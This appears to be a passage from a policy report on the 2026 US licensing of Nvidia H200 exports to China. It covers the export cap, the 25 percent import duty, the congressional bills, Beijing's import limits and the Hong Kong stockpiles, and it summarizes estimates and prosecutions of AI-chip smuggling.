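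Nvidia could get under both limits by selling half a B200, which would have a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have anticipated this, because its summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulations do not repeat that condition, but they cap exports of each product at half of its American shipments. A chip designed only for China would have no American shipments, so its cap would be zero.

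### The 50 percent cap

The cap limits a product's exports to China and Macau relative to its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The American count runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the license application. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, which for a single product is equivalent to counting chips.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worked out the cap for the H200. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85 percent of them were for use in the United States:

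2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

The MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates a higher cap of about a million, assuming that nearly all two million H200s went to American customers. He adds that Nvidia could perhaps sell another million H100s, since they also fall below the technical limits.

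The cap on sales to China rises by one H200 for every two additional H200s that Nvidia ships to American users. CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, predicted in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the cap would grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off.

BIS can check this condition more easily than most, because it mainly involves adding up sales. The hard part is establishing where American customers use their chips, since a cloud company in Seattle may install some of its H200s in Ireland, and those shouldn't count.

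An application that exceeds the cap goes back to a presumption of denial, but officials can still make an exception. BIS can also rewrite the rule without asking for public comment. CNAS therefore calls the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint".

### Protecting American customers

The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. This covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including Blackwell chips as well as H200s. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. McGuire traces the idea to the GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress had dropped the month before.

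Taken literally, these promises are hard to make. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with the same manufacturing process and the same advanced packaging. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026, and Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what its main customers wanted. With supply this short, nearly every factory slot or memory stack used for a Chinese customer's H200 could have been used for an American buyer's chip. Nvidia could more easily make these promises for chips it already had in stock, but it was also going ahead with new H200 production for Chinese customers, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

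McGuire concludes that BIS would have to block most or all of the exports if it applied the rule faithfully. BIS would also have trouble catching a false certification. An American company whose order was late could complain, but it would need to show that sales to China had caused the delay. To check for diverted factory capacity, BIS would need to see TSMC's order books, and IAPS points out that TSMC has no incentive to report how it divides its capacity. The promises not to delay American orders or divert factory capacity don't protect customers in allied countries, who compete for the same chips.

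### Laboratory tests and customer screening

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. The laboratory chooses a sample and tests its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

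This is probably the easiest condition to verify, but it provides little new information because the H200's capabilities are already well understood. Its main effect is to bring chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can tax them.

Screening is much harder because it concerns what happens in China. The exporter must confirm that the chips will not be used for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must tell BIS how the buyer will physically protect the chips.

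Further conditions apply if the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must list the intended remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the license does not cover, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a prohibited user access to such a model over a network.

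Before granting a license, BIS can compare the list of remote users with its own records and reject buyers it distrusts. Once the chips are in China, BIS depends largely on the buyer's cooperation. It cannot turn off an H200 remotely. It can threaten to refuse future licenses, but IAPS doubts that this would deter a company that had already bought several hundred thousand chips in one order. BIS is also unlikely to notice if someone copies a model's weights from one Chinese server to another.

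The most likely buyers make the problem worse. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to report its customers against the Communist Party's wishes, and notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Tencent is on the US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, though this alone does not rule out an export license.

The certifications have some force because an exporter that knowingly lies to BIS breaks the law, and Nvidia has enough to lose that it has reason to be careful. McGuire objects that the government would rarely be able to prove that the exporter knew a certification was false. Congress was, however, providing more money for enforcement. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that a spending bill that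 had passed both chambers by mid-January set aside at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on who may use advanced chips and for what.

### Sales that BIS still presumes it will refuse

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a seller ships H200s to China from a third country (a "reexport" in the regulations), BIS still presumes denial. The same applies if a Chinese buyer wants to transfer its chips to another company in China, or if an exporter wants to supply Russia, Iran or another arms-embargoed country.

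It also applies to Chinese-owned companies abroad. An exporter now has some chance of getting a license to send H200s to an Alibaba data center near Beijing, but BIS would presume denial if the data center were in Singapore. McGuire thinks this helps the United States by keeping Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud companies around the world, but hurts it by putting all the licensed chips inside China, where BIS has the least control over their use.

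### The 25 percent charge

When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he wrote that 25 percent of the proceeds would be "paid to" the United States. A direct charge on exports would probably be unconstitutional. Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports under that clause because exporters paid in proportion to the value of their cargo, not their use of harbor services. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's price would also be based on value. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a license application. The 15 percent deal of August 2025 was open to the same objections.

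The administration's solution was to tax the chips as they entered the United States. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that puts a 25 percent duty on certain AI chips. He acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

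TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from Taiwan to China would be a reexport, which BIS presumptively denies. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where it pays the duty and has them tested before sending them to China. On a chip with an import value of $30,000, the duty is $7,500.

Two details keep exporters from avoiding the payment. Customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The testing must also take place in US customs territory, which legally excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can store and handle goods without paying duty.

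Almost all chips that stay in the United States are exempt from the duty. The exemptions cover chips for large data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. Mayer Brown notes that the duty also applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers in other countries. Sellers can often avoid it by shipping those chips directly from Taiwan.

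The proclamation covers only two narrow ranges of performance. One is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 combined with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. Applied to the manufacturers' specifications, the rule and the duty give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below the limits for case-by-case review? | Subject to the duty? |
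|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The government could license the H100 and the MI300X, but it would collect no money from doing so. CNAS and IAPS both infer that it intended to approve only the H200 and the MI325X, which it could tax.

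It is unclear whether the arrangement would survive in court. In its favor, the duty is formally a tax on imports, and section 232 gives the president wide discretion. But the government requires these chips to enter the country before they can go to China and exempts nearly all those that stay, so in practice the duty is a tax on exports. IAPS notes that federal courts have been skeptical of novel uses of tariff powers, but it doubts that Nvidia or AMD would sue, since the arrangement lets them sell to China.

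IAPS estimates that the charge could raise at most about $6.75 billion, from sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. That is small compared with federal tax revenue, which was about $5.2 trillion in 2025.

### How the administration and Nvidia defended the sales

In the rule, BIS says the change is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States and to keep American buyers from losing out on factory capacity.

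David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued more broadly that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give Washington some leverage, than for export controls to push China into building its own (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). On this view, the earlier restrictions had helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers win customers from American companies.

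The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the sales on similar grounds. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the ban had given Beijing the protected market it wanted for its own chipmakers. It adds that the H200 belonged to a 2022 design generation, and that Nvidia had since released Blackwell and planned to release its successor, Rubin, in 2026.

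Nvidia praised the decision for striking "a thoughtful balance that is great for America", according to *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), an opinion column in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms of its licenses. China's position was unclear, and in January its customs officers were reportedly holding up H200s at the border.

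Critics also worried that if BIS allowed China to buy half as many of each older chip as American customers had bought, Nvidia could ask for the same treatment for Blackwell a year later. McGuire calculates that the formula could then permit the sale of 2.5 million GB300s, Blackwell chips far more powerful than the H200. No statute prevented BIS from raising its limits, and several members of Congress began drafting one that would.

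### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it 77 to 20 in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill in December. The January rule revived part of the idea, but as a promise exporters make to BIS, which BIS can waive or change.

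Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025. He compared it to the law on arms sales, which requires the government to notify Congress before approving a major sale. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted no and that Darrell Issa, also a Republican, voted present. On January 12, the full House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.

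The committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act set different rules for chips depending on their power. For the H200 and its equivalents, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a license, and Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution. This would rarely stop a determined president, who could veto the resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms sales law, Khawam writes, and none has blocked a sale. But the notice would make each proposed chip sale public and force the administration to defend it.

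The bill would require the department to refuse licenses for Blackwell and other more powerful chips. The department would also have to refuse them for H200-class chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, so that Nvidia could not design new ones to fit just below the limit, as it had with the H20. Existing licenses for H200-class chips would end, and the department could grant no new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The bill would also let approved American cloud providers install chips in most other countries without some of the licenses they now need, a provision meant to win over companies that sell abroad.

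Sacks opposed the bill. When someone on social media described it as an attack on the president's authority, he replied, "Correct." Khawam considers the constitutional objection weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority over exports comes from laws Congress passed. In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established who organized the campaign.

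The bill then stalled until the summer, when its supporters attached it to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. WBIW reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had put his version into the Senate's text (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing condemned that step and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

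The sponsors' last major obstacle was getting the consent of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3, the day his committee questioned Jensen Huang, again Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. By December 9, the House's final version of the defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

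None of this was law yet. The proposed ban on Blackwell-class chips had also shrunk during negotiations, from the two years the committee agreed on in January to a minimum of 18 months in the December version. During the ban, BIS would be unable to loosen controls on Blackwell chips as it had for the H200.

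## How many H200 chips reached China

The Chinese government was blocking most H200 sales while Congress debated whether to block them. A US license lets Nvidia ship chips to a particular buyer, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to bring them into mainland China. Almost no buyers got that permission in the first half of 2026, and the companies that got it later received far fewer chips than Washington had licensed. By late October, Nvidia had probably sold 60,000 to 80,000 H200s to Chinese customers. On November 17 it said it was no longer shipping them.

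### Licenses without deliveries

Nvidia started making H200s for China before it knew whether China would accept them. In early January, Chinese officials reportedly told technology companies to pause their orders, according to Fortune (2026). Jensen Huang said at a trade show that week that the chips were already "flowing through the line". Quartz reported that he expected Beijing's approval to show up as purchase orders, not a formal announcement.

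Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, Beijing approved the purchase of 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*, which cites Reuters. At an estimated $30,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would have cost $12 billion to $16 billion. But the approval came with conditions, which one source said the companies found too restrictive, and they had not ordered anything, according to the same source.

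The American side was slow too. In February the US government granted a license for what Nvidia described in its annual report as "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Nvidia still had not delivered any chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that month that she did not know whether China would allow any imports.

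Earlier licenses had led to little trade. The US government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, and Nvidia reports that they brought in only about $60 million. During the stalemate over the H200, Nvidia stopped making the chip for China and moved that TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, according to a Financial Times report that Asia Times summarizes.

### The first deliveries

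Beijing began to relent in July. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which points out that a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

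On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House committee that H200 shipments to China had started but that the quantity was "trivial". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The US had just approved three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

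In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

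These deliveries used only a small part of what the US licenses allowed. The Financial Times reported a limit of 100,000 chips per buyer, while other press reports put it at 75,000. For ten buyers, the total would be one million or 750,000. CNAS's estimate of the cap on H200 exports to China, 850,000, falls between those totals, and McGuire's matches the higher one.

### How and why Beijing limits purchases

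Every H200 purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Companies have to say how many chips they want and what they need them for. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that they also have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Officials want companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference wherever possible.

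Most of this comes from unnamed sources. Neither the NDRC nor the industry ministry answered Reuters' questions in November. In July, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China's position on US chip exports was consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade, but he did not explain why China was restricting the imports.

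Reports and commentators suggest three motives. The most common explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would lose customers if companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. Analysts told Feng that limited H200 imports would ease a training bottleneck and give domestic chipmakers time to catch up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, doubted that Chinese chips could fill the gap soon.

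Beijing has also cited cybersecurity, partly because the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China. Chinese officials worry that someone could tamper with them there, according to TechRepublic.

Finally, China may be using the imports as leverage in its wider dispute with the United States. HotHardware and Quartz both raise this possibility, but neither cites a Chinese official or document that confirms it. Beijing eased its restrictions two months after President Trump visited for a summit, but Chinese companies were also growing shorter of computing power, so the timing doesn't settle whether leverage was the motive.

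A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains the details of the policy. If officials were mainly afraid of hidden flaws in Nvidia chips, they would have little reason to prefer those chips for training and Chinese ones for inference. They would also be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent install 20,000 H200s on the mainland. Security fears may still help explain why the first deliveries took so long.

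The restrictions are expensive for Chinese AI companies. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers have also turned to weaker Nvidia products. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards may not all be delivered, however, and large H200 purchases also looked likely in January.

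### Chips in Hong Kong

Beijing required each company to keep most of its licensed H200 allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Regulators have been directing buyers to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border. US export controls treat a shipment to Hong Kong as a shipment to China. The license requirement that Washington imposed on the H20 in April 2025 also covered Hong Kong and Macau, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore reached China under US rules, but Chinese customs does not count it as having entered the mainland market.

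Companies don't need to move the chips to use them, because their engineers on the mainland can legally run jobs on a Hong Kong cluster over a network, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Finding a place to install the chips is difficult because Hong Kong is short of land and electricity. Its data centers have a total capacity of only about 581 megawatts.

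An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts once its processors, fans and network cards are included. The power needed for 600,000 chips, before cooling, would be

600,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kW = 750 megawatts.

That is more than all of Hong Kong's data centers can supply, and other customers already use much of their capacity. A single buyer with 90,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, almost a fifth of the total. One person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but had trouble finding a way to use them there.

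The power shortage may suit Beijing's industrial policy. If Chinese companies could run hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, those chips would take almost as much business from Huawei as chips in Shenzhen would.

### The November halt

On November 6, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Eleven days later, Nvidia gave the first official figure for its sales. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. Those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter.

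Kress also said for the first time that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She said the company had left them out of its forecast, but that alone would not mean much, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no data center chip revenue from China for the quarter that then brought in $2.4 billion. Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent, AsiaOne reports. It is also unclear whether buyers can still bring the chips already in Hong Kong into mainland China.

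Several explanations are plausible. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, so Nvidia may have seen no point in sending more. The company was also in a leadership crisis. Huang had resigned on November 12, and on the day of the earnings call the board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Caixin considers the new management much more cautious about China. According to Eastmoney's translation of the call, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), the board's chairman said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang and was looking for a new chief executive.

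Nvidia could probably also sell its unused H200s outside China, and might do better there, because demand for Hopper chips is strong. Eastmoney reports that Kress told investors some customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia would have to bring the H200s back from Hong Kong or get permission to send them elsewhere.

### Comparing the counts

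Nvidia has not said how many chips it sold for $2.4 billion. The prices reported in January give a rough estimate:

$2.4 billion ÷ $40,000 = 60,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

The true number of H200s could be lower. "Hopper products" may include H20s or other equipment, and Nvidia may have charged more by the autumn. A university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each (about $66,000), according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 36,000 chips. But the university probably paid a dealer's markup, and large companies buying directly from Nvidia would pay less.

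The table below separates the different counts. They overlap, so it makes no sense to add them up.

| Stage | Number of H200s | Date in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by Beijing | 400,000 for three companies; later perhaps under 200,000 in total | January; July | HotHardware; The Straits Times |
| Ordered | No reliable total | | |
| Licensed by Washington | 750,000 to 1 million | May to August | About ten buyers, at 75,000 or 100,000 each |
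| Made, and held by Nvidia | About 500,000 | August | Tom's Hardware |
| Sold | 60,000 to 80,000 | Quarter to October 25 | Estimate from revenue |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November | AsiaOne |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | November | AsiaOne |
| Installed and running | Unknown | | |

The sales estimate fits the reported deliveries fairly well. If "several" companies means four to six, they received 40,000 to 60,000 chips. Buyers may be keeping some of the rest in Hong Kong.

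The 600,000 chips in storage are harder to explain. At $30,000 each they would cost $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have sold most of them for $2.4 billion. It probably still owned them, which would be consistent with the 500,000 it reportedly held in August. But Kessler said in July that very few H200s had reached even Hong Kong, so almost all of them must have arrived in less than four months. If they went through the United States as the January rule requires, the import duty could have been as much as

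600,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $4.5 billion.

Nvidia would have had to pay this, with no refund, on chips that mostly had no confirmed buyer. That is possible but seems an odd choice. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people, and some of the chips may have been held outside Hong Kong.

Nvidia also reported revenue of $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong in the quarter to July 26. This figure is weak evidence of H200 deliveries to China because it covers all of Nvidia's products, including those shipped to other countries for these customers. Less than two weeks before the quarter ended, Kessler also described H200 exports to China as trivial.

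Even the small deliveries are useful to the companies that got them. A cluster of 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of its peak speed can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months. That is nine times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but a sixteenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. If 600,000 H200s are in storage, they could match the compute of the Grok 4 run in less than a month, given enough power and a network to connect them.

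## Smuggled chips and the limits of enforcement

Nvidia's licensed sales of 60,000 to 80,000 H200s are small next to the number of controlled chips that smugglers have probably diverted to China without a license.

A Malaysian company that lawfully buys H100s for a data center in Johor diverts them if it ships them to a buyer in Shenzhen without a license. If it instead rents time on them to a Chinese AI company, that is not diversion, because the customer gets computing power but no chips. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could also buy controlled chips lawfully until the headquarters rule took effect.

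### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most detailed public estimate, concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

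Epoch used indictments and press investigations, which describe how chips left the legitimate supply chain, and reporting from inside China on the dealers who resell them there. Chinese law does not forbid this resale. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to about the same total.

For the first stage, Epoch listed the publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up almost 90 percent of that: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000) and chips bought by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch then allowed for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody has detected. It ran a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random many times, but the midpoints of its assumptions give a similar answer. They count three-quarters of the Supermicro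 chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest:

106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 = 191,000

If 80 percent of this is accurate, and investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch's simulation gave a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. A rate of 80 percent gives 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million. Epoch considers that whole range plausible. It chose the central value of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

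For the second stage, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers and the New York Times found nearly 100. One of those found by the Times described a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the H20 was banned and, according to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally. It also added chips that users bring in without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

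The combined estimate averages the results of the two methods. Its lower bound, 290,000, is higher than that of either method because averaging makes extreme results less likely when the methods' errors are independent. But the methods use some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

The estimate would be too high if many of the alleged diversions failed or never happened. Megaspeed is the largest source of doubt, and Epoch's own model allows that none of Megaspeed's chips may have reached China. Leaving Megaspeed out of the simple calculation lowers the result from 610,000 to about 430,000. Epoch may also have counted some chips twice, because it treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate, while prosecutors alleged in December 2026 that some of the diverted Supermicro servers were for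 Megaspeed. The estimate would be too low if smugglers avoid detection better than people who commit tax or corporate fraud.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that smuggling is negligible.

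### Other estimates

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure for 2024 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and added its own median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. That gave a total of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 had been 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment became public, so this one case raised it by 30 percent.

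Epoch's figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful Blackwells. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS. They all make it likely that smuggling brought in hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but they are not precise enough to show whether the total was 300,000 or a million.

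### Three prosecutions

The Supermicro case is the largest. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that they are accused of conspiring to send China about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing H200s and B200s through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company passed on most of the rest too. Supermicro (2026) said that it was not a defendant and that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor.

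On December 8 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in a new indictment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege he ran a Chinese electronics company with ties to the military and used his businesses to hide orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial. The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when the first indictment came out. No court has ruled on the charges.

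In the second case, Hao Global, a small company in Texas, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China.

In the third case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with exporting 400 A100s to China through a company that presented itself as a real estate business. They said law enforcement had stopped two further shipments of newer chips. By Epoch's measure, the 400 chips equal 126 H100s, about a thousandth of the alleged Supermicro total, so a few large cases matter far more to China's supply than many small ones.

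### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it recorded the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch's figure of 50,000 possibly diverted chips is the difference between the two counts. Some of these chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

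The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

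*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less orderly account of the handover from The New York Times. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case, saying that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused to meet the lawyer, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. Some officials still worried that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

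Press reports have since added to the suspicion. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. This suggests that the "no sell" list did not work, though it does not show that the chips went to China. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), a Bloomberg story, says that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang.

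BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, citing a "significant risk" that it was or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS can list a company without proving a crime. The December indictment alleges that Megaspeed played a role but does not charge the company.

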